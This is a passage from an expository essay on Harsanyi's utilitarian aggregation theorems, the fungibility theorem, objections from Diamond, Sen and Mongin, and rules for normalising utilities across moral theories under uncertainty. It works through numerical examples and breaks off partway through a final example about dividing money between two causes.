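*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) presents a similar proof in which the planner hands out fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's utility is 0 for a coconut and 1 for a banana. The planner's utility is 0 when both get coconuts and 1 when both get bananas. Ann's weight is the planner's utility for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. If the planner finds this as good as a 60% chance of two bananas and a 40% chance of two coconuts, Ann's weight is 0.6. Bob's must then be 0.4, because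 the weights have to add up to 1, the planner's utility when both get bananas. The airport official could set both weights at 0.6, but a planner who accepts Pareto indifference can't. If Ann values an apple at 0.5 and Bob values a strawberry at 0.8, giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62 to the planner.

Both proofs assume that the planner can pair any outcome for Ann with any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi relied on such an assumption without stating it, as the philosopher Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983, and Coulhon and Mongin (1989) call Harsanyi's initial proof faulty. The theorem is still correct. Later authors proved it without the assumption, but their proofs need more algebra and don't give unique weights.

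### Where the weights come from

Harsanyi proved that weights exist, but he didn't show what they should be. A planner who gives Ann and Bob equal weight meets all of Harsanyi's conditions, including strong Pareto, and so does one who gives Bob a hundred times as much weight as Ann. We can work out either planner's weights from their past choices, but that doesn't help a planner who is still deciding how much Bob's interests should count.

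Giving everyone a weight of 1 doesn't help, because the planner can turn any positive weights into 1s by rescaling each person's utility. The planner also can't find the right scales by studying how Ann and Bob choose between lotteries. Harsanyi noted that two people with identical preferences among lotteries may still differ in the zero and the unit of their utilities.

Philosophers disagree about what the theorem implies for comparisons between people. Richard Jeffrey thought such comparisons follow from it, given a planner whose ranking we judge to be fair. John Broome thought the theorem presupposes them, and Jacob Nebel has argued that it neither implies nor presupposes them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Nebel, since the numbers in the sum are primarily the planner's utilities, which the weights connect to each person's own scale. The fruit example supports this reading, because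 the planner needed to rank outcomes that affect both Ann and Bob but did not need to know whether Ann enjoys a banana more than Bob does.

A planner who can compare people's levels of well-being can get further by requiring impartiality, which means that exchanging the levels of two people makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Let v and w be two levels. Ann at w and Bob at v must be as good as Ann at v and Bob at w, so with the weights folded into the utilities,

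U_Ann(w) + U_Bob(v) = U_Ann(v) + U_Bob(w).

Rearranging gives

U_Ann(w) − U_Ann(v) = U_Bob(w) − U_Bob(v).

Moving from one level to another is therefore worth the same number of units for both people, which gives them a common scale. But the planner has to know when Ann and Bob are equally well off, and can't learn this from their choices between lotteries.

Harsanyi also proposed a thought experiment for comparing people's utilities. An observer has an equal chance of becoming Ann or Bob, with that person's tastes as well as their fruit. Suppose the observer values being Ann at 0.5 with a coconut and 0.9 with a banana, and being Bob at 0 with a coconut and 0.8 with a banana. Moving from the bottom to the top of Ann's scale then adds 0.4 on the observer's scale, while the same move on Bob's adds 0.8, so Bob's utilities get twice the weight. This ratio depends on the observer's judgement of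 what it would be like to be each person, and another observer might judge differently.

Equal weights can produce odd results even on a common scale. Suppose Ann cares only about her own welfare, a, while Bob cares about the average of her welfare and his own, b. The sum of their utilities is

a + (a + b)/2 = 1.5a + 0.5b.

Ann's welfare counts three times as much as Bob's, because Bob is generous. A planner who wants to treat their welfare equally must either give Bob's utility function more weight or remove his concern for Ann from it.

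### One agent with several utility functions

A single person can have conflicting aims, much as a society can. The LessWrong essay *A fungibility theorem* gives the example of someone who cares about their own welfare, their family's welfare, the survival of civilisation and the welfare of all mammals. They can measure each of these with a function but have no settled way to trade one for another. Unlike Harsanyi's planner, this person doesn't start with an overall utility function.

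The essay presents a theorem that it credits to Stuart Armstrong. Give each available option a list of scores, one for its expected value according to each function. Suppose that for any two options, the agent can also choose a lottery between them, with any probabilities. If the agent chooses an option and no available option is better by every function, then the chosen option has the highest value of

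c₁ × V₁ + c₂ × V₂ + … + cₙ × Vₙ,

where the V's are the scores and the c's are constants, none of them negative and at least one of them positive. In this sense, an agent that never passes up an option better by all its functions acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum.

The condition about lotteries is essential. Suppose two functions give three options the scores (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). No option is better than another by both functions, so an agent could reasonably choose the compromise, (4, 4). But (4, 4) never has the highest weighted sum. With weights w and 1 − w, the options get 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4, and at least one of the first two is always 5 or more.

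Once the agent can toss a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), it can get expected scores of (5, 5). These are higher than (4, 4) on both functions, so the compromise no longer meets the theorem's condition.

To prove the theorem for two functions, draw each option as a point, with its first score on the horizontal axis and its second on the vertical:

1. The agent can choose any lottery between two options, so every point on the straight line between two available points is also available. The available points therefore form a region without dents or holes. Here it is the triangle with corners at (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).
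2. The points that are better than the chosen point by both functions form a quadrant above it and to its right. If the agent hasn't passed up a better option, this quadrant doesn't overlap the region of available points.
3. When two regions without dents don't overlap, we can draw a straight line between them. This line passes through the chosen point, because the point belongs to one region and touches the other.
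4. Write the line as c₁ × V₁ + c₂ × V₂ = constant, with the quadrant on the higher side. Neither c can be negative, because the quadrant extends forever to the right and upwards, and with a negative c it would eventually cross the line.
5. Every available point lies on the line or on its lower side. The chosen point therefore has the highest weighted sum.

With three functions the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane. The essay's appendix, *Proof of fungibility theorem*, gives the argument for any finite list of functions.

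The slope of the line is the exchange rate between the two functions, but one choice may not determine it. Suppose the compromise had scored (6, 6) instead of (4, 4). It would then beat the coin toss and have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. If an agent chooses it, we learn only that one unit of the first function is worth between two-thirds of a unit and one and a half units of the second.

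The weights may also depend on the set of options. A commenter on the essay pointed out that this can happen even when an agent follows a rule that never selects a dominated option. For example, suppose the agent chooses the option with the highest product of the two scores. From all lotteries between (10, 0) and (0, 10), the agent chooses (5, 5), which has the highest weighted sum only if the weights are equal. From all lotteries between (10, 0) and (0, 20), the agent chooses (5, 10), which has the highest weighted sum only if the first function has twice the weight of the second.

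The reply is that such an agent does badly if we look at both choices together. Suppose that, before learning which set it will face, the agent thinks that each is equally likely:

| | From the first set | From the second set | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest product | (5, 5) | (5, 10) | (5, 7.5) |
| Fixed weights of 3 and 2 | (10, 0) | (0, 20) | (5, 10) |

The fixed weights give the same expected score on the first function and a higher expected score on the second. The agent gains by giving up score on the second function where it is scarce and collecting it where it is plentiful. This is why the essay applies its theorem to policies, which are plans for how to act after any series of observations, rather than to single choices.

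The same discussion exposed a weakness in the theorem as practical advice. Someone could use a bargaining procedure or some other method to choose a compromise, and only then calculate the weights that would have led to it. The weighted sum would describe the decision correctly without having helped to make it.

### Whether expected scores are all that matters

Both theorems assume that the value of a lottery depends only on the expected value of each function, and not on how the functions vary together. In the blog post *Harsanyi's trick*, Schwarz shows how strong this assumption is by applying Harsanyi's reasoning to a holiday.

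Suppose a traveller cares only about how far away a holiday is and how long it lasts. We measure both from 0 to 1, and the traveller finds the farthest trip with no time there exactly as good as the longest holiday at home. We define the distance of a lottery as the average distance of its possible trips, and define its duration in the same way. If we also assume that the value of any package, including a lottery, depends only on its distance and duration, Harsanyi's argument implies that the value of a holiday is distance plus duration. The traveller then can't value each additional kilometre less than the one before, or value a long stay more when the place is distant. The result even depends on whether we measured distance in kilometres or in their logarithm.

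These restrictions come from the assumption about lotteries. A coin toss between staying at home and travelling 10,000 km has an average distance of 5,000 km, but a traveller may well prefer to go 5,000 km for certain.

We could avoid this particular problem by replacing distance with a sub-utility measured by lotteries over distance alone, but the airport official's preferences show why that isn't enough. The official gave cost and noise constants of 0.6 each, and so valued the mixed toss at 0.6. If we improve the matched toss to give a 52% chance of the best cost and the best noise level together, its expected sub-utility on each input is 0.52, compared with 0.50 for the mixed toss. But its utility for the official is only 0.52. The official still prefers the mixed toss, even though the matched toss is better by both functions, for the sensible reason that the matched toss might turn out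 badly in both ways at once. The fungibility theorem therefore shouldn't persuade an agent to use a weighted sum unless the agent already cares only about the expected value of each function.

Schwarz thinks that Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism depends on the same trick. But the planner, unlike the official, has a reason to be indifferent between the two tosses. Ann and Bob are each indifferent between them, so a planner who prefers one doesn't prefer it for Ann's sake or for Bob's. An official who prefers the mixed toss overrules nobody, because cost and noise don't have preferences.

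A sum can also be derived without lotteries, and Schwarz considers this route more plausible. The economist Marcus Fleming published such a derivation for people in 1952. His main condition was that if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, the situation of everyone else makes no difference to which outcome is better. This is the tenant's preferential independence with people as the inputs, and it likewise requires at least three of them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the construction with a small gift of apples to Ann. The planner marks off amounts of bananas for Bob, and then of coconuts for Cat, that are each as valuable as the gift to Ann, just as the tenant marked off floor areas against a step in rent. The resulting sum ranks outcomes that are certain but, like the tenant's, needn't rank lotteries correctly.

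### Fair lotteries and equal results

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying expected utility to the planner's own preferences. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine, and Ann and Bob need it equally. A planner could give it to Ann or toss a coin for it. A third option, included here for comparison, is a matched toss in which both are treated or neither is:

| | Heads | Tails | Ann's chance | Bob's chance |
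|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Toss for the dose | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | ½ | ½ |
| Treat both or neither | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | ½ | ½ |

With equal weights, the planner's sum has an expected value of 1 in every row. Diamond thought that tossing a coin for the dose is better than giving it to Ann, because the toss gives Bob a fair chance. This preference is consistent with Pareto indifference, since Ann and Bob aren't indifferent between the first two rows, but it violates expected utility. If the planner finds (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally good, a lottery between them can't be better than either.

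A planner who agrees with Diamond might rank lotteries by the sum of the square roots of people's expected utilities. Giving the dose to Ann scores 1, and tossing a coin for it scores about 1.41. If Ann wins the toss, the planner can give her the dose or toss again, and tossing again still scores higher, however many times she wins. To stop, the planner must take into account that Bob has already had his chance.

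A defender of Harsanyi can describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair toss is different from never having had a chance, and if Bob minds the difference, it belongs in his utility function. The planner can then prefer the toss without violating expected utility. This reply works less well if Bob doesn't mind, because a planner who still insists on fairness is distinguishing between outcomes that everyone finds equally good. That violates Pareto indifference, unless fair treatment is good for Bob whether he minds or not.

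People who care about equality of final results may prefer the third row to the second, because treating both or neither always leaves Ann and Bob equal, while tossing a coin for a single dose leaves one of them worse off. This preference is compatible with expected utility. A planner could assign 0 to (0, 0), 0.8 to (1, 0) and to (0, 1), and 2 to (1, 1), so that the third row has an expected utility of 1 and the second only 0.8. But the preference violates Pareto indifference, because Ann and Bob each have an even chance of treatment in both rows.

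The problem with this view becomes clearer if we improve the second row slightly. Suppose the winner of the toss gets a better medicine, worth 1.1 instead of 1. Ann and Bob now both prefer the second row, which gives each of them an expected utility of 0.55. A planner who values equality enough will still choose the third row, against the wishes of everyone affected. Greaves nevertheless accepts that anyone who values equality in itself has a principled reason to reject this kind of Pareto condition. The planner can argue that Ann and Bob are judging by their chances, and that once the coin has landed, one of them will be glad of the choice and the other won't.

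Both objections are to Harsanyi's assumptions, not his reasoning. Diamond rejects the condition that the planner follows expected utility, and egalitarians reject Pareto indifference. Someone who shares either concern has to either give up the sum of individual utilities or find a way to include fairness or equality in what is good for each person.

### Is it a sum of well-being?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that even if the planner accepts all the conditions, the resulting sum isn't utilitarian, because utilitarians add up well-being and Harsanyi added up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. These utilities represent how people choose between lotteries, or which lotteries are better for them. Sen called Harsanyi's theorem "primarily a representation theorem" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015), meaning that it shows how to write down the planner's preferences, not that well-being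 should be added up.

To see the difference, suppose that well-being comes in amounts and that everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. Compare an outcome in which Ann and Bob have 5 units each with one in which Ann has 10 and Bob has none:

| | Total well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 4.47 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

A utilitarian finds the two outcomes equally good, but a planner who adds utilities prefers the first. Philosophers call this planner a prioritarian, because the planner gives a unit of well-being more weight when it goes to someone who has less.

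The same square root determines how each person should treat risk. Someone with this utility function prefers 5 units for certain to a coin toss between 10 and nothing. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, a planner who accepts the theorem can't choose how to treat inequality independently of how people should treat risk. A planner who thinks that people should avoid risks to their well-being must also favour the worse off, while one who thinks they should be neutral about such risks must be a utilitarian.

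Harsanyi could therefore complete his case by showing that people should be neutral about risks to their well-being. Broome calls this claim Bernoulli's hypothesis and finds it implausible at first sight. It implies that a coin toss that would either double your well-being or reduce it to zero is exactly as good for you as keeping what you have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect argument for neutrality. The theorem and impartiality together imply that everyone must have the same attitude to risk, and neutrality seems less arbitrary than any particular degree of caution. This supports neutrality only modestly, since the square root also treats everyone alike.

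Sen imagined a conversation in which one speaker asks what numbers for welfare could mean if they aren't von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The other answers that they reflect his own views about levels of welfare and the gaps between them. Harsanyi was unconvinced. He called Sen's proposal a "camouflage operation" because people who adopted it would choose exactly as utilitarians do but use terminology that hid this.

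Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that words like "well-being" were indeterminate before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another for the person living it, but their use of the word didn't settle whether one improvement was twice as large as another. She compares this with asking whether one box is "twice the size" of another, which could refer to its sides, its faces or its volume. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method is one way to make the question precise. Greaves doesn't claim that well-being and utility were always the same thing, but if we adopt this method, the planner's sum is a sum of well-being, and Harsanyi didn't confuse utility with some other quantity that already had a definite measure.

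This defence works only if the alternatives are no better. One alternative is to ask how many years in one state of health are as good as a year in another, but that assumes well-being adds up over time. Another is to ask how many people's small benefits are as good as one person's large benefit, but that assumes the utilitarian sum from the start. The least demanding alternative is to ask people to rank improvements directly, as Smith and Dyer did when they asked for the level of health halfway between two others. If such answers mean something definite, Sen's question does too, and its answer could be that the planner is a prioritarian. If, like Machina, we can't tell what the question means, Greaves's position is hard to avoid.

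She also concedes that even if each person's utility measures that person's well-being, Harsanyi's conditions lead only to a weighted sum of well-being, whereas utilitarians want equal weights. D'Aspremont and Mongin obtain equal weights by adding a condition like impartiality, under which exchanging people's utilities makes no difference.

### People with different probabilities

The coin tosses in the proof work because everyone agrees that each side has a probability of one half. As the post *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* points out, people often have to decide without knowing the probabilities. If they then disagree about what the probabilities are, the theorem no longer applies.

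Suppose Ann thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow and Bob thinks there is a 10% chance. They still agree about coins, so Harsanyi's argument applies to coin tosses and the planner's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. Now consider two bets, each affecting only one person's utility:

| | If it rains | If it stays dry | That person's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's bet | Ann gains 1 | Ann loses 9 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 |
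| Bob's bet | Bob gains 9 | Bob loses 1 | 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 |

Ann is indifferent between her bet and no bet, and so is Bob, because her bet doesn't affect him. The planner must therefore be indifferent too. If Ann has any weight, the planner must then also think the chance of rain is 90%. By the same reasoning, if Bob has any weight, the planner must think it is 10%. The planner can't believe both, so either Ann or Bob must have a weight of zero. Strong Pareto rules that out, so no planner is acceptable. Philippe Mongin proved general results of this kind in 1995.

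A bet between the two of them suggests which condition to give up. If it rains, Ann gains 1 and Bob loses 1, and if it stays dry, the reverse. Each expects to gain 0.8, so both want the bet. A planner who weights them equally has no reason to arrange it, because their gains and losses cancel whatever the weather. Ann and Bob both want the bet only because they disagree about how likely rain is, and they can't both be right.

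According to Greaves, Mongin and d'Aspremont argue that a planner should defer to people's tastes but need not defer to their beliefs about matters of fact. On this view, the planner can apply the Pareto conditions only to lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. The planner can then still use the weighted sum, and calculates its expected value with the planner's own probability of rain.

This conflict doesn't arise for one agent torn between several utility functions, because the functions don't contain probabilities. The agent uses the same chance of rain to calculate the expected value of each. But its beliefs may change over time. After comments by Wei Dai and others, *A fungibility theorem* acknowledged that a policy that looks better by every function today might not have looked better yesterday, and that it is unclear which beliefs the agent should use when adopting weights.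 Once it has adopted them, new evidence should change its probabilities but not its weights.

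## An agent unsure which of several utility functions is right

Someone may think that only one utility function is right but not know which, unlike the person in *A fungibility theorem*, who cared about several aims. For example, they may be nearly sure of average utilitarianism, the view that the best world has the highest average well-being, but give some credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability) to total utilitarianism, on which the best world has the highest total. Harsanyi's planner had no obvious weights for Ann and Bob, but here the credences seem to provide the weights. The agent would multiply an option's utility according to each theory by their credence in that theory, then add the results.

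Philosophers call this rule maximising expected choice-worthiness. An option's choice-worthiness, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The rule treats doubt about morality like doubt about the weather, but someone who doesn't know whether it will rain still has one utility function with one unit, while each moral theory has its own function and its own unit.

### Average against total utilitarianism

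In the LessWrong post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong describes an agent with a credence of 99% in average utilitarianism and 1% in total utilitarianism. In an otherwise empty universe, the agent can create either one person with a well-being of 2 or a thousand people with a well-being of 1 each.

| | Average | Total | Weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 2 | 2 | 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 2 |
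| A thousand people | 1 | 1,000 | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99 |

The agent creates the thousand people, even though it believes this choice is almost certainly worse. Dividing total utilitarianism's numbers by 1,000 gives 0.002 and 1, which still represent the same theory. The expected utilities are then 1.98 for the single person and 1.00 for the thousand, so the agent creates the single person instead. If one unit of total utilitarianism is worth r units of average utilitarianism, the agent creates the thousand people whenever r is above about 0.1, but neither theory contains any information about r.

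The credences are therefore only one of the two factors in each weight. An agent with these credences and an r of 1 makes the same choices as one with credences of 50% each and an r of about 0.01, so we couldn't tell them apart from their behavior.

The problem gets worse when a theory can assign extremely large values. Armstrong adds a third option, in which ten thousand people each have a well-being of 0.000001, and invents a theory on which value is average well-being multiplied by two to the power of the population. Even if the agent's credence in this theory is only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent, the agent should choose the third option, because its expected value is a number with more than 2,900 digits.

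### Three rules on one table

A normalisation rule calculates the units from the theories' own numbers. Armstrong worked on such rules with Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who compare several of them in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Suppose an agent has five options and gives a credence of 0.6 to one theory and 0.4 to another:

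| Option | First theory (0.6) | Second theory (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 |
| Q | 5 | 8 |
| R | 3 | 10 |
| S | 5 | 7 |
| T | 0 | 10 |

The range rule sets the difference between a theory's best and worst options to 1. Both ranges are 10, so we divide both columns by 10.

Another rule scales each theory so that its best option is 1 above its mean. The first theory has a mean of 4.6, which is 5.4 below its best option, and the second has a mean of 7, which is 3 below its best. We divide the first column by 5.4 and the second by 3.

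The variance rule uses all the numbers. For each theory, we square every option's distance from the mean and average the squares, which gives a variance of 10.64 for the first theory and 13.6 for the second. We then set both variances to 1 by dividing each column by its standard deviation (the square root of its variance), which is 3.26 for the first theory and 3.69 for the second.

Multiplying by the credences and adding gives these totals:

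| Rule | P | Q | R | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | Q |
| Best minus mean | 1.11 | 1.62 | 1.67 | R |
| Variance | 1.84 | 1.79 | 1.64 | P |

S and T never win, because Q is at least as good as S under both theories, and R is at least as good as T. The three rules each choose a different option from the same theories and credences. They differ only in how much a unit of the second theory counts. It is worth 1 unit of the first theory under the range rule, 1.8 under best minus mean, and 0.88 under variance.

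Armstrong finds best minus mean the most appealing rule. The mean is the utility the agent can expect from choosing at random, so the rule sets the gain from choosing the best option instead to one unit for every theory. But this greatly favours a theory like the second, under which most options are nearly as good as the best.

### The case for variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord judge the rules by a principle of "equal say", which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over the agent's decisions. They reject best minus mean because it treats a theory and its reverse differently. Reversing the second theory, so that its worst option became its best, would change the distance from best to mean from 3 to 7, and each unit would count for less than half as much.

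In their objection to the range rule, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. On the second theory, almost every option is either forbidden or permitted, so a single lie spans the theory's whole range. The range rule therefore makes that lie as bad as the drop from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony. If saving a life counts as one happy life, then under this rule Sophie should lie only to save more than about 200 million people. Even if her credence in the second theory were one in a hundred million, she would need to save about 200.

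The variance rule reduces this problem. A theory that divides the options into two groups has a large variance relative to its range, so the rule gives it a smaller unit. Two arguments support the rule more directly.

The first is geometric. Each theory's column is a point in a space with one dimension for each option. A column with the same number in every row can't affect any choice, so we can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such column. For the first theory, that column has the theory's mean, 4.6, in every row. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is √53.2, or about 7.3. For the second theory, it is √68, or about 8.2. These distances are the two standard deviations multiplied by √5, so giving the theories equal distances also gives them equal variances.

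The conclusion depends on what distance means. If distance is the largest difference in any row, the argument supports the range rule instead. If it is the sum of the differences, the argument supports a rule based on the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer ordinary distance because it treats all directions alike, but they don't think this alone settles the matter.

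The other argument adapts the idea of voting power, the chance that one more vote changes the result of an election. Suppose we know nothing about how an agent's credences are divided. We add a tiny amount of credence to one theory and ask how much this should improve the agent's decisions, according to that theory. If two options differ by d according to the theory, the chance that the extra credence changes the choice between them is proportional to d. If the choice does change, it improves by d. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to d², and the average of d² over all pairs of options is twice the variance of the theory's utilities. Theories with equal variances therefore gain equally from a little extra credence. If we counted only the chance of changing the decision, we would average d instead and get a different rule.

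The principle of equal say is open to dispute. Theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, and a theory on which nearly every decision matters enormously may simply have high stakes. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree with one another about whether the principle shows how theories really compare. They think it is more clearly relevant if theories have no true exchange rate and an agent needs some principled way to act, or if the agent wants to prevent a theory with a tiny credence from controlling its decisions.

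### How much each option counts

The mean and the variance also depend on how much each option counts, and the calculations above counted all five equally. If we add an exact copy of T, which none of the rules chose, the standard deviations become 3.44 and 3.55, and the variance rule switches from P to Q. If we add a copy of P instead, the best-minus-mean rule switches from R to Q. Copies caused the same problem in the Analytic Hierarchy Process. Copies don't affect the range rule, but new options that are worse than the others can. If we add one that scores −10 by the first theory and 5 by the second, the first theory's range doubles, and the range rule switches from Q to R.

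Armstrong tests the rules against several conditions. All of them pass some, such as not depending on what the options are called and responding smoothly to changes in credence. The conditions that separate them are:

| Condition | Range | Best minus mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theory and its mirror image have the same unit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copying an option makes no difference | Yes | No | No |
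| Observations that don't matter make no difference | Yes | Yes | No |

As an example of the last row, suppose an agent will learn which of two equally likely situations it is in, and then choose between two actions. The first theory gives a point for the right action in the first situation, and the second theory gives a point for the right action in the second. If the options are policies and all policies count equally, the two theories have the same variance.

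Now suppose that in the second situation the agent will also see a letter written in one of a hundred equally likely shades of ink, and can choose a different action for each shade. Neither theory gives the ink any importance. But a policy chosen at random will now get the second situation right for about half of the shades, and will rarely get it right for nearly all or nearly none. The variance of the second theory falls by a factor of 100, so its unit becomes ten times as large. Its best, worst and mean policies stay the same, so the other two rules don't change. (If ink were the only thing the agent could observe, both variances would fall equally, and the variance rule would pass too.)

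Armstrong thinks this is a serious worry because agents constantly observe details that don't matter. He concludes that the range rule, which he calls the "dumbest", has the best formal properties, even though he doesn't see why the worst possible result should affect the scale. But a rule can satisfy these conditions without helping Sophie, so they can't be the only test.

A defender of variance can reply by fixing a measure, which gives each option a number that determines how much it counts. Splitting an option into copies or shades of ink then makes no difference, provided that the option's number is divided among them. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose using the agent's original credences about which options it would face, before it had any evidence. If the agent used its current credences instead, the exchange rates between theories would change whenever it learned something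 about its future choices. They admit that hardly anyone could do this calculation, but they see their rule as a standard for what it is right to do, not as a procedure for deciding.

A commenter on Armstrong's post saw a practical advantage for variance. An agent can't check every possible policy, but it can estimate a variance from a random sample, which would probably miss the best and worst policies. Another suggestion was to ignore policies that no theory recommends and take the mean over the theories' favourite policies, picking a theory at random. If the theories are picked according to credence, this can count credence twice. Suppose the credences are 0.9 and 0.1, and the two options score (1, 0) and (0, 1) under the two theories. The mean scores are then (0.9, 0.1), so normalising by best minus mean divides the first theory's scores by 0.1 and the second's by 0.9. After multiplying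 by the credences, the first theory has 81 times the weight of the second instead of 9 times.

### Recomputing the scale for every choice

An agent could avoid thinking about all possible options by normalising only over the options in front of it. Ted Lockhart proposed the range rule in this form in 2000. Take three theories with a credence of one-third each:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
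|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the agent can choose only A or B, the range rule gives 1 to the option each theory ranks higher and 0 to the other. Theories 1 and 3 rank A above B, so A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3. Theories 1 and 2 rank B above C, and theories 2 and 3 rank C above A. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Someone can exploit this. Suppose that the agent has A, and that losing £1 is slightly bad according to every theory:

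| Trade | Theories in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay £1 to exchange A for C | 2 and 3 | C, and £1 poorer |
| Pay £1 to exchange C for B | 1 and 2 | B, and £2 poorer |
| Pay £1 to exchange B for A | 1 and 3 | A, and £3 poorer |

The agent is back where it started but £3 poorer, which is worse according to all three theories, and it would repeat the cycle. The fees don't stop it because, when there are two options, the rule uses only each theory's ranking of them. A fee matters only if it is large enough to reverse one of these rankings.

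Replacing range with variance wouldn't help, because with only two options every rule of this kind reduces to comparing the credence on each side. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to prove that all such rules produce cycles. They don't regard the cycles as decisive, and an agent that foresaw all three offers could refuse the first. They are more concerned that normalising within each choice gives every decision the same stakes according to every theory, even though whether to tell a small lie may be a minor question for a utilitarian and a grave one for a follower of Kant.

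Fixing the scale once, over all three options, removes the cycle. Each theory has a range of 2, a mean of 1 and a variance of 2/3, so their units are equal whichever rule we use. Armstrong notes that the rules always agree in an exactly symmetric case like this one. The agent's totals are:

- A: (2 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1
- B: (1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1
- C: (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1

The agent is indifferent between the options and won't pay to exchange one for another. If the credences are instead 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the totals are 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, so the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. The preferences can't form a cycle whatever the credences are, because an option's total doesn't depend on which option it is compared with.

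A fixed scale can still have awkward effects when the agent learns something important. Suppose the agent normalises average and total utilitarianism by their expected ranges while it thinks the universe is equally likely to have room for 10¹⁰ or 10²⁰ people. If it then learns that the smaller number is correct, total utilitarianism's range is about five billion times smaller than expected, and the theory has almost no influence on its choices. Recomputing the scale would restore that influence but could again make the agent's choices inconsistent.

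### Multiplying instead of adding

Some rules need no common scale. The simplest is to follow the theory the agent thinks is most likely to be right. But an agent that is 51% sure of one theory would then ignore the other, even when the options are nearly equal under the first theory and the chosen action is terribly wrong under the second.

A more appealing rule comes from John Nash's 1950 work on how two people should divide the gains from an agreement. Nash measured each person's utility from the disagreement point, which is what they get if they fail to agree, and chose the option with the highest product of the two gains. Doubling either person's utilities doubles every product, so the ranking stays the same. Nash's rule therefore works without the ratio between units that a sum requires, though it needs a zero point for each utility and a sum does not.

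Nash also proved that his rule is the only one that meets all four of these conditions: the choice doesn't depend on the units or zeros of the two utility functions; no available option is better for both people than the chosen one; the rule treats the two people alike; and removing options that the rule didn't choose doesn't change its choice. The range rule violated the last condition when a terrible option changed its choice from Q to R.

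We can put theories in place of the two people, using credences as exponents if they are unequal. The difficulty appears with lotteries. Suppose two theories have equal credence, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and the agent can toss a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1):

| | First theory | Second theory | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) for certain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) for certain | 0 | 1 | 0 |
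| Coin toss (expected utilities) | ½ | ½ | ¼ |

The agent prefers the toss to both of its possible results, which expected utility forbids.

Like the planner who ranked lotteries by square roots, the agent would want to keep tossing, even if each new toss shrank the prize by a tenth. Suppose the coin lands on (1, 0), which has a product of 0. A new toss between (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) has a product of 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, so the agent would toss again. After ten more tosses on the same terms, only about a third of the prize would be left.

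The agent could instead calculate the product for each result and then average the products. The toss then has a value of 0, the same as each of its results, which is consistent with expected utility theory. But (0.1, 0.1) for certain has a product of 0.01, so the agent would choose it over the toss, even though the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 under each theory, compared with 0.1 for the certain option. Harsanyi's theorem, applied to theories instead of people, implies that an agent can avoid both problems only by using a weighted sum. It could still use Nash's product once to choose the weights.

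The disagreement point is also hard to define for a single agent, since there are no separate parties who could refuse a deal. Suppose the agent has ten hours to divide between two causes, one with value only under the first theory and the other only under the second. If the disagreement point is zero hours for each cause, the product is highest at five hours each. If the agent already spends four hours on the first cause and we count that as the disagreement point, the product is highest at seven hours for the first cause and three for the second.

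### Anchoring on a dollar or a shared judgement

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed giving $1 the same value in every theory. The scale would then depend on small changes like those the agent faces, rather than on the best and worst policies it could conceivably follow.

Using the dollar as the common unit causes trouble when money hardly matters in one of the theories. Suppose two theories both give a lie a value of −10, but $1 is worth 0.5 in the first and 0.001 in the second. If we rescale the theories so that $1 has the same value in both, the lie costs $20 in the first and $10,000 in the second. Because money has so little value in the second theory, the rescaling magnifies that theory's other values. The commenter suggested replacing the dollar with a small share of everything the agent owns. An hour of the agent's effort is another candidate, since it has some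 value in nearly any theory on which the agent can do some good.

The commenter later noticed another problem, which affects effort as well as money. Suppose the agent has $100 to divide between two causes, and each theory's utility is the logarithm of the amount spent on its cause. The agent has credence 0.6 in one theory and 0.4 in the other.

1. The agent begins with $50 for each. An extra dollar is worth 1/50 by both theories, so their units are equal, and the best division is $60 and $40.
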